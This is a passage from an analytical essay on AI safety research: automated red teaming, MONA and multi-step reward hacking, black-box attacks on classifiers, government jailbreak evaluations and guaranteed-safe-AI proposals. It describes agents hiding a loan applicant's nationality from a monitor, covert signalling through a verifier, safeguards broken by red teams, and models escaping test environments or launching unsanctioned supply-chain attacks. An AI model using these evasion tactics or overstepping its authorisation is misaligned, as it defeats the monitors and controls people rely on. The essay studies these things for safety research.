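This work is closer to alignment than the image proofs, because the agents failed without an attacker and the tester had to find the failures before anyone relied on the agents. But it assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. If a system's abilities suddenly jumped, as Soares expects, records from before the jump might not include the failure that matters.

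### From simulators to chatbots

A language model can write the test cases for a chatbot. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a DeepMind research chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7 per cent. When the team rewarded the question-writing model for provoking such replies, the rate rose above 40 per cent, but the model had learned to exploit a single weakness, and 78 per cent of its questions contained the same word.

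The approach resembles the search for agent failures, but none of the 2019 group's seven members was an author (the Huang listed is Saffron, not Po-Sen). Perez and colleagues thank Uesato and Po-Sen Huang, among many others, for conversations, engineering support or comments. So people outside the group could develop this kind of test, although they drew on published research on adversarial examples.

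The red teaming by Perez and colleagues lacks two strengths of the earlier work. Their 40 per cent figure describes questions written to cause trouble, and they did not weight it to estimate how often an ordinary user would get an offensive reply. They also had to identify offensive replies with a classifier that makes mistakes, whereas a driving simulator can detect with certainty whether a car has hit a wall. They recommend using automated red teaming alongside human testers, who found different failures.

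Uesato and Po-Sen Huang worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions and can search the web for evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided the goal of a helpful, correct and harmless chatbot into 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. They gave each participant one rule and asked them to get the chatbot to break it. They then trained a second model on the participants' verdicts to predict when a reply breaks a rule. They used those predictions, together with people's preferences between possible replies, as a reward for Sparrow. Participants then tried again to get the chatbot to break the rules.

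Sparrow broke the rule in 8 per cent of these conversations. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78 per cent of the time.

Sparrow's development resembled much of the 2019 programme. Its developers wrote the specification in separate parts, attacked each part, trained on the failures and repeated the process. They used human judgements to learn what they could not write as a formula. However, a rule in ordinary language is much less exact than a condition on pixels, and raters did not always agree on whether Sparrow had broken one. The 8 per cent figure is only an average over what these participants tried. Some harms don't appear in any single conversation, and the training could worsen biases between groups of people.

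Sparrow's rules concern the model's own conduct, so the work counts as alignment, but people still tested the model by trying to make it behave badly. Uesato and Huang were two of 34 authors, so the similarity to their earlier research is only weak evidence that they shaped the method.

Uesato also led *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), a paper about what to reward. Outcome-based feedback depends only on the final answer, while process-based feedback depends on each step of the reasoning. The difference matters because mistakes can cancel out. A model that adds 3 where it should subtract 3, and later makes the opposite error, gets the right answer by a method that will fail on other problems. Robustness researchers would find this distrust of a good final score familiar, though the research involves neither an attacker nor a guarantee. In *MONA*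 (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues credit Uesato and his co-authors with proposing feedback on individual steps to encourage good reasoning, and they use such feedback in their own experiments.

Four of the seven members, Gowal, Huang, Stanforth and Kohli, later worked with Sumanth Dathathri on *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, which appeared in Nature in 2024. A text watermark slightly alters a model's choice of words to leave a pattern that a detector can find. It helps people tell whether a text came from a particular model, which is useful against misuse but doesn't change the model's aims. Robustness researchers would naturally ask whether the pattern survives deliberate editing. Watermarking doesn't involve proofs about the model's behaviour, which were the group's earlier speciality.

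Watermarking shows that ordinary-looking text can carry a hidden message. Farquhar and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model could, in principle, conceal its reasoning in what it writes, and one of their experiments produced a model that did so.

### MONA: removing the incentive to cheat later

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, studied multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later cheat. Developers usually fix reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which doesn't work if the overseers can't recognise it.

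Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the largest value of

reward now + expected sum of later rewards.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent to maximise

reward now + overseer's approval now.

The overseer, who can be a person or another model, judges whether an action looks useful for the rest of the task without seeing its outcome. The agent can therefore learn a long plan, but training only encourages steps that make sense to the overseer.

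In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code earns 1.0 on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. With ordinary training, easy tests lead to a total of 1.9 and thorough tests to 1.5, so the agent learns to write easy ones. With MONA, the reward for the code doesn't affect how the agent learns to write tests, so both kinds of test earn 0.9. This removes the incentive to make the tests easy, though in this example it doesn't create one to make them thorough.

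Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. When a MONA agent chooses an action, its training gives it no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent may still have an incentive to make the current action look better to the overseer than it is.

They tested MONA on three small tasks. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had only two steps.

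| Task | Possible cheat | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | Write correct tests that are trivial to pass | High measured reward, but poor code | Lower measured reward, but better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
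| Push one block into a hole that a camera is watching | Block the camera with one block, then push both into the hole | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one block |

The loan experiment shows most clearly how an overseer can miss the problem. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application, and after a short period of training it detected almost none. But the agent with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the agent's performance fell sharply. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

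This check follows the same logic as a robustness test, and it revealed what the monitor had missed.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the nationality in its wording. The researchers suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The monitor's penalty may therefore not be why the agent learned to pass on hidden information.

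In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the overseer could use real outcomes. They had a fixed copy of a model make the loan decision, and based the overseer's approval of the rewritten application on the result. The cheating returned, because the agent could now earn approval by covertly passing the applicant's nationality to the other model. Trusting measured results over a designer's opinion had served robustness researchers well, but MONA works only if the overseer judges the plan before any result comes in.

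MONA does not prevent cheating within one step. In the coding task, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The method also reduces performance, since an agent can't learn an effective strategy that its overseer would reject as a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They also note that it removes only the incentive that comes from this training, so a model that acquired unwanted aims in some other way might still pursue them.

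Even so, MONA is much harder to dismiss as streetlight work than the proofs about image classifiers. Its camera task is a simplified version of the sensor tampering that Wentworth's Carol avoids thinking about, and the method is meant for agents whose plans people cannot fully understand. The experiments are too small to show that it would work on such agents.

Ian Goodfellow, whose panda image helped make adversarial examples famous, was one of MONA's seven authors. He and David Elson built the pilot version of the coding task, and he helped design and run early experiments, but the paper does not list him as a core contributor. Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar developed the project's goals and plan. Nobody from the 2019 group was an author, but Farquhar and colleagues thank Uesato for conversations about feedback on reasoning steps and for early ideas about the coding task.

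Like interval bound propagation, MONA gives up some performance to make a system easier to evaluate. Gowal's group trained networks that a crude calculation could check, and MONA trains agents to use plans that a limited overseer can judge. But Farquhar and colleagues do not cite the work on interval bounds. They name Christiano's 2014 alignment proposal, approval-directed agents, as the earlier idea with a similar aim.

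## Robustness researchers in government safety institutes

Nicolas Papernot, whose defensive distillation Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, now co-directs a Canadian government programme that funds AI safety research. He mainly chooses other people's projects. Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models itself. Its testing rules closely resemble those used in robustness research, but it is hard to find out who introduced them there.

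### Attacking a classifier from outside

Most of the attacks on image classifiers described so far need the network's gradient, which an attacker can normally compute only with access to its inner workings. In 2016 Papernot, Patrick McDaniel, Ian Goodfellow and others showed how to manage without that access. CIFAR's *Nicolas Papernot*, a profile by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, credits him and his collaborators with the first practical attacks of this kind on deep networks. They worked like this:

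1. Ask the target classifier to label a small set of pictures.
2. Train a second network, the substitute, on those labels.
3. Make new pictures from the old ones, ask the target to label them too, and retrain the substitute. Repeat this several times, doubling the set each time.
4. Find harmful changes using the substitute's gradient, and send the altered pictures to the target.

The third step saves a great many questions. Each new picture is

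x + λ · sign( slope of the substitute's score for the label of x ),

where λ is a fixed step size. These pictures lie in directions where the substitute's answer changes fastest, so the target's labels show where it switches from one answer to another. The substitute doesn't have to be an accurate copy, because a change that fools one network often fools another trained on the same task.

Papernot's group tried this on a handwritten-digit classifier that the company MetaMind ran online. After 6,400 queries, the classifier misread 84 per cent of the altered digits. The success rate was 96 per cent against a similar service from Amazon and 89 per cent against one from Google. A company therefore can't protect a classifier just by hiding how it works. The result is also encouraging for government testers, who may see only a model's answers.

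The same year, Papernot and Goodfellow released CleverHans, a free library of standard attacks. A defence can look strong merely because its designers programmed the attack badly, and shared code removes that source of error. It doesn't help when designers choose the wrong attack, which was the usual problem with the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke in 2020.

Papernot also worked on privacy. In one of his methods, several models learn from separate parts of a data set, then vote on labels for training a final model, with random noise added to the vote count. No attacker, however clever, can then learn much about any one person's record by studying the final model. Like Kolter's certificates, this is a mathematical guarantee against the worst case, and it requires a precise definition of what the attacker must not learn.

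### Choosing what Canada funds

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. CIFAR received 27 million of that to run an independent research programme and appointed Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the University of Montréal, to direct it. Papernot told Brooks (2024), in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, that studying AI in the presence of malicious users gives his group "a worst-case perspective on AI performance".

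He and Régis chair a council that sets priorities and decides on grants. The council started with nine other members (Lowey, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, 2025). The institute cannot regulate anyone. A separate stream of government-directed projects runs through the National Research Council (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Question Period Note*, 2025).

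| Announced | Projects | Canadian dollars | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | 100,000 each | Misinformation, trustworthy language models, safety in real-world uses |
| November 2025 | 2 | 700,000 each | Dialect bias, AI-generated evidence in court |
| February 2026 | 4 | 165,000 each for the first year | Alignment, as part of a British-led funding scheme |
| March 2026 | 8 | Over 1 million in total | Social sciences and humanities |

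Two of the first ten projects funded by CIFAR's AI safety Catalyst Grants are about adversarial robustness. In one, Gauthier Gidel in Montréal plans to adapt attacks on images to search for weaknesses in language models, which would directly test whether the field's tools carry over. The other aims to protect knowledge graphs, the stores of linked facts behind some search tools, from tampering. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, also lists an alignment project in which Gillian Hadfield uses debate to assess and improve how AI agents reason about human norms.

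The February 2026 grants are closer to what Wentworth would want. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes Linglong Kong's project on whether retraining a model that resists correction is a trustworthy safety measure. Zhijing Jin hopes to use game theory to prove limits on misaligned behaviour in groups of AI agents. Bei Jiang will estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect, much as Uesato and colleagues did for simulated agents in 2018. The fourth project uses simulated physics data to study how AI systems learn, which is only indirectly relevant to alignment.

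Project titles can be misleading. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes one of the March grants, for work on "deceptive alignment", as a project about chatbots whose apparent empathy leads people to trust them too much. Alignment researchers normally use that phrase for a model that behaves well to hide its real aims. On a generous count, about a quarter of the 24 projects deal with an AI system's own aims or conduct.

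In a CIFAR webinar that Lowey reported on in February 2025, Papernot and Régis said they would start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, bias and threats to privacy, rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota, 2024) had argued for putting loss of control and catastrophic misuse first. The February 2026 grants partly reflected those priorities, though they were made under the British institute's scheme.

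The programme has had little time to produce results. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that it spent 2.4 million dollars on 12 projects in its first year. The achievements CIFAR highlighted include a tool for detecting disinformation campaigns, still in development, and a study of the accuracy and reliability of 11 leading models. Neither is evidence that Papernot's early research mattered. Eleven people chose the projects, and a good machine-learning professor who had never attacked a classifier might have chosen much the same ones.

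His training is easier to see in another idea Lowey reported. He suggested using cryptography to make the developer, rather than the regulator or the public, bear the cost of testing whether a model has a particular property. Regulators would then need neither huge computers nor much trust in the company. Someone used to assuming the other side may cheat would naturally look for a solution like this, but it works only for properties that can be defined exactly.

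### Counting hours instead of pixels

The British institute went by the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025. From early on, its work included testing safeguards against people trying to get round them. That month, its safeguards team published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which gives developers a plan in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must withstand.
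2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan how to keep checking them after release.
5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The first step is in effect a threat model. Much of the evidence in the third step comes from red teams, which are most informative when, as in an adaptive attack, they know how the safeguards work and can change their approach as they learn. The fourth step goes further than most robustness papers, because a claim about a classifier normally covers one fixed network, while a company keeps changing its product and attackers keep learning from one another.

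The institute measures the effort needed to defeat a language model's safeguards by the working time of experts, because these safeguards have no equivalent of ε, the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. They found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

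A success rate alone would not show this improvement, because both models eventually failed. However, one team's time is only an upper bound on how long an attack needs to take. A more skilled attacker may be quicker, and once someone publishes a successful method, the next person may need only minutes. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems, which makes expert hours a less reliable guide to how much effort an attack will take.

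Whether safeguards that take seven hours to break are strong enough depends on who is trying to break them. The institute addressed this in May 2025 in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, an example of a safety case for misuse safeguards. In the example, an imaginary developer uses red teaming to estimate how much effort an attack takes, then estimates how many people would give up before succeeding. Suppose 200 people would misuse a model if it took ten minutes, but only 5 of them would persist for seven hours. The safeguards then stop 195 people, though the remaining 5 may be the most determined and dangerous. The numbers of people are guesses about human behaviour, and robustness research has no method for estimating them.

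### Rules without names

The close resemblance between these rules and those of robustness research suggests that robustness researchers were involved, but the institute published the principles under the name of its safeguards team. Its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, names few members of staff. They include the director, Adam Beaumont, the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and none of these three made their name in adversarial robustness.

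Irving comes closest to being a robustness researcher, but he is better described as an alignment researcher who also worked on attacks. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow and on the automated red teaming by Perez and colleagues. Before that, at OpenAI, he had proposed with Christiano and Dario Amodei that people could supervise very capable AI systems by having them debate each other.

The institute has also worked with outside robustness researchers. In October 2025 it published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, on how attackers could corrupt a model's training data. Carlini co-wrote the study.

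The British case is better evidence that the field's rules carry over than that its people do. Anyone can write threat models and adaptive attacks into official guidance, but researchers who knew about both still designed classifier defences that were later broken. The institute broke every system it tested, which suggests that it employs people who are good at attacking models, but they may have learned this in security work or on the job rather than in robustness research.

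### Early access and its price

Government testers can examine models that a university would see only after release. By early 2024, the British institute had begun testing models before their release, and by July 2026 it was also attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally to catch misbehaving models. Its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so, like a university, it cannot demand this access.

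That became a problem in September 2026, when the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials considered them secure. Anthropic had not given the institute the latest version of Mythos and did not explain why. The US reversed its policy in October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident testing would continue. But when a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported.

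Canada's position is weaker still. According to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026), it got access to Mythos through its cyber security centre in June 2026 by joining Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Papernot's programme funds research and does not test models before release. In October Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which may improve Canadian researchers' access to unreleased models.

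Testers who depend on early access also give up some openness. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the British institute would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. This is reasonable, since a developer who knew the tests could train a model to pass them. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner persuaded their field by publishing attacks that others could run, and outsiders can't check the seven-hour figure by rerunning the tests. Papernot has more freedom to publish, because CIFAR generally makes the work it funds public and open source.

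### When no attacker is involved

Robustness researchers in government have worked on misuse safeguards, where the opponent is human, but Papernot has at least taken a public position on models that attack without being asked. In October 2026 he and Régis were among 463 experts who signed an open letter about AI models that had broken out of their test environments. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, the signatories wanted an international body to set standards, public reports of failures, and for developers to keep models that can hack disconnected from the internet by default until there are safer ways to connect them. The letter supports research on alignment, but its most immediate demand is containment, which limits what a model can do whatever its aims are. Papernot's background suits that argument, though his published research does not show that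 he has worked on changing a model's aims.

Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that Canada gave its safety institute another 2 million dollars in December for research on cyber defence, including the security of AI agents. This is also mostly security work.

The British institute also works on alignment. By February 2026 the funding scheme it leads had 27 million pounds and was supporting 60 alignment projects. Its Red Team, which publishes the work on safeguards, also tests whether models sabotage safety research or act against their users' intentions. The institute has also had to investigate a failure of its own, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test in 2026. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack.

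One of the Red Team's results shows why outside testers are valuable. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra appeared much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in the Red Team's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than previous OpenAI models. The two results come from different tests and need not contradict each other, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have missed the problem.

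## Formal-methods researchers and the attempt to prove AI systems safe

OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute both tested GPT-6 Astra, and their results gave different impressions of how safe it was. More tests might not settle the matter, because no set of tests covers everything a model could do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argued that tests alone are not enough for the most dangerous systems and proposed mathematical guarantees of their safety.

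Researchers who want to prove AI systems safe point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also worry that a system could recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than it supports proof, since bridge engineers also rely on inspections and generous safety margins.

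### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what nobody knows about them.
- **A safety specification** states precisely which effects are acceptable. Ideally the public would have a say in how much risk it allows.
- **A verifier** checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check for themselves.

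The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of that limit, provided the estimate is certain to become correct with enough computation.

Five of the 17 authors have backgrounds in formal methods or in the logic behind them. Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley and Jeannette Wing of Columbia had each published an earlier research programme for verifying AI. Joseph Halpern of Cornell had worked on mathematical definitions of causation and harm, which a specification needs in order to rule out hurting people. Alessandro Abate of Oxford had trained neural networks to serve as certificates, and Clark Barrett of Stanford had built software that searches for proofs. The machine-learning researchers included Yoshua Bengio, who wanted AI to infer many possible world models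 from data, and Christian Szegedy, one of the three people who produced the panda picture.

### A battery, worked through

Suppose a hospital owns a battery that holds 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and lets an AI system trade electricity with it. At least 20 kWh must stay in the battery in case the mains fail. Let s be the charge now, u the amount the system buys over the next hour (negative if it sells), and w everything else that affects the charge. A simple world model is

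next s = s + u + w, where −30 ≤ u ≤ 30 and −5 ≤ w ≤ 5.

The wiring sets the limits on u. Losses and sudden changes in the hospital's demand go into w, which the model does not predict. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and also for things that can't. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that a model that only puts the temperature below 50 degrees may be correct without being exact.

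The specification is

20 ≤ s ≤ 100 at the end of every hour.

The verifier only has to check that each decision satisfies

25 ≤ s + u ≤ 95.

If it does, w cannot push the charge out of bounds. The same argument applies every hour after that, so a battery that starts within its limits stays there. Suppose the battery holds 50 kWh and the system proposes selling 30 because prices are high. That would leave 20 kWh, which w could reduce to 15, below its limit, so the verifier would reject that sale but allow one of 25.

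The AI system could also submit a whole controller, such as a small neural network that computes u from s. The verifier must then show that the condition holds for every s from 20 to 100. It can split that range into short pieces and bound the network's output on each one, using the interval calculation that Gowal's group used on images. This is easy for a network with one input and a few layers.

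The AI system that designed the controller could be an enormous language model, but nobody has to prove anything about it. Ammann largely accepts that such models are too complicated to reason about mathematically. The verifier acts as a gatekeeper between the model and the battery, and if it rejects the controller, a simple backup controller takes over. In this example, the backup could always steer towards 60 kWh, and would get within 5 kWh of it in two hours from anywhere within the limits.

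A gatekeeper can also limit what an untrustworthy system communicates through its choices. With 50 kWh in the battery, 56 whole-number values of u pass the check. By choosing among them, the system could send an accomplice nearly six bits of information every hour, enough for one letter of the alphabet. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. If the verifier accepts only the cheapest safe trade, and there is just one, the system can either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This defence would not depend on recognising a hidden message, whereas the monitor in DeepMind's loan experiment looked for forbidden words and missed one.

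### When the meter is wrong

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified the design of its landing computer, but nobody had proved that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor in the computer wouldn't fail.

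The hospital's battery has the same problem. If its meter reads 10 kWh too high, it shows 50 when the battery holds 40. The system then sells 25, the verifier approves, and the battery is left with 15 kWh or even 10, although every line of the proof is correct.

Ammann proposes adding a monitor that compares each reading with the range the model predicted and switches to the backup controller if the reading falls outside it. This would work well for some faults. If a group of cells failed and the charge fell from 50 to 35 in an hour with no trading, the monitor would detect the drop and the backup would restore the charge. If the charge fell from 25 to 10, the monitor would detect it too late. It would never detect the faulty meter, because readings that are all 10 kWh too high still rise and fall by the right amounts. The hospital would need a second meter for that, and someone would have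 to foresee the need for it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, likes runtime monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". His complaint about the word "guarantee" is fair, but combining a proof with monitoring still makes sense as engineering, because the proof depends on the world model and the monitor checks part of that model.

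Dickson also accuses the proposal's supporters of promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe, a formal-verification researcher who later joined the British programme, replied that the specification itself may include probabilities. For the battery, suppose the chance that w goes outside its limits is at most one in a million in any hour. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the chance that this ever happens in a year is at most

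8,760 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The verifier can therefore certify a failure rate below 1 per cent a year. But a million hours is 114 years, so the figure of one failure per million hours has to come from watching many batteries or from a theory of how they fail. The guarantee still rests on testing, but people now test the battery instead of the AI system. This is a real gain for anyone worried about deceptive models, because a battery can't recognise a test and behave better during it.

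Dickson also objects that a proof does not show which machine it applies to. The controller in the hospital's basement might differ from the one the verifier approved. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help, though people would then have to trust the hardware.

Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* raises a more theoretical objection. It reports that even simple forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. Such problems can be very hard to solve, but a proposed solution can be checked quickly. The objection to guaranteed safe AI is therefore weaker than it may seem, because the proposal has a powerful AI system do the hard search and the verifier do only the easy check.

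### When the specification has to mention people

The 20 kWh reserve is only a substitute for what the hospital cares about. If an emergency needs 35 kWh, patients will come to harm even if the controller meets the specification perfectly. The specification also doesn't require the controller to be useful. A controller that holds the battery at about 60 kWh and never makes a profitable trade satisfies it, just as a program that always returns 0 satisfied the first specification in the opening section. A second requirement about cost would easily fix this.

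"No patient comes to harm" is much harder to specify. The world model would have to include the patients, their equipment, and what the staff do in a power cut. The specification would also need a baseline, because harm means being worse off than in some alternative. The British programme's researchers want to be able to limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. If the mains fail, the controller leaves the battery idle, and a ventilator stops, the controller has done no harm by that standard. A different baseline, such as what a competent engineer would have done, would require a definition of a competent engineer.

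Ammann replies that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can define states that a particular system must avoid, as the battery's does. This works where somebody already knows which states are dangerous, and she expects it to suit power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well. She rules out chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. The same problem would arise with the battery if the AI system could also message the hospital's engineers, because the proof would not cover a message urging them to lower the reserve to 5 kWh. A commenter on her post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and nobody in the discussion gave a convincing answer.

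Both sides have also argued about how to guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine won't produce a dangerous virus. Dickson thinks a guarantee would require simulating an infected human body. Ammann would check only whether a virus's proteins could get it into human cells, and she accepts that this cautious rule would also ban some useful gene therapies. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, another of the 17 authors, answered that he had never wanted a machine to judge which sequences are safe. Under his proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else.

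Omohundro's version is the most convincing of the three and the least ambitious. "This sequence is on the list" is a specification that a computer can check exactly. The board still has to make the difficult judgement about biology, and a proof doesn't help with that.

Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest criticism is that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when explaining why guarantees are feasible, but about the urgent dangers of near-future AI when explaining why guarantees matter. The 2024 paper partly supports this criticism. Dalrymple and colleagues offered strategies for "solving this problem in general", including for systems more intelligent than people, while Ammann's later defence covers a much smaller area. She does argue that many narrow applications could together provide wide protection, especially for software and infrastructure that a dangerous AI system might attack.

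### Safeguarded AI, the British programme

The proposal has had an unusually well-funded trial in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme backed by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, ran the programme from the start. He is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, and he did not come to the subject through an academic career in verification.

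The programme began in mid-2024 with three areas of work. One group would build a mathematical language and software for world models, specifications and proofs, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described the aim as developing the safety standards needed for "transformational AI". The original plan also had the political purpose of building agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

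Many of the recruits were formal-methods academics who kept their university posts. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including ones led by Abate, by Mirco Giacobbe in Birmingham on certificates for systems that behave partly at random, and by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey on a logic for verified machine learning. Seven of the 22 have closed. ARIA also funded six teams to study how society should govern the technology, and planned to spend £14.2 million on three to six teams for the software itself (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). Nine teams began work on applications, two of them led from Oxford (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

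The plan then changed several times.

| When | What changed | ARIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | It cancelled the machine-learning area, which had a budget of £18 million | General AI models would soon have most of the abilities it had meant to pay for |
| Early 2026 | It dropped the second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity | AI was advancing faster than expected, and the need for security was urgent |
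| By May 2026 | Dalrymple became technical adviser and Ammann replaced him as director | He had decided to change roles after laying the programme's foundations |
| May 2026 | A new plan moved the £18 million into tools and made society's resilience the main goal | International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the time available |
| By December 2026 | It backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million | It wanted to find out whether AI could help prove production software secure |

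In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple describes the first decision. Applications for the £18 million were about to close when he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and they did. The agency deserves credit for abandoning a third of its own plan so quickly, though the teams that had spent months preparing bids may disagree.

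We learn more about the original idea from the second change. The programme had assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA says events proved this wrong. A gatekeeper protects a hospital only from AI systems that have to go through that gatekeeper. If anyone can use a comparable system without a gatekeeper, the hospital's main concern is an attack from outside, and it needs software with fewer vulnerabilities.

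Dickson had expected formal verification to remain useful mainly for computer code, and the programme has ended up focusing on code. This doesn't prove him right, because ARIA did not say that the proofs had failed, and by cancelling the second round it gave up its best chance to find out how well they worked on power grids and supply chains.

The results so far are modest. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* highlights a team working on medicine supply, which interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and is now working with industrial partners. This is useful preparation, but the summary, from December 2026, describes no grid, battery or supply chain running under a proof of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. It also lists no programme director, although it still carries the announcement of Ammann's appointment. The programme has until the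 end of 2027.

### Kathleen Fisher's move from DARPA

Kathleen Fisher, a specialist in programming languages, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. She had taught at Tufts University, worked at AT&T Labs and directed the information office of DARPA, the American defence research agency on which Britain modelled ARIA. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) said her appointment was likely to raise questions about a shift towards defence research.

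As a programme manager at DARPA, she also created High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced the best evidence that formally verified software can withstand determined attackers. Its researchers built flight software with machine-checked proofs, including some for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. The programme later won a DARPA award as the most influential of its decade, according to London Tech Week's *Kathleen Fisher*. Fisher's first period at the agency ended in 2014, according to Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher, PhD*, so other people oversaw much of the work.

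The dates suggest that Safeguarded AI was already turning towards cybersecurity before she arrived. In the November 2025 interview, more than two months before she started, Dalrymple already wanted the programme's first demonstration to be a formally verified firewall, and he cited HACMS as proof that it could be done. Her influence on the decision is clearer through her earlier results than through her role as chief executive. She runs the whole agency, and no public account describes her part in this programme's choices.

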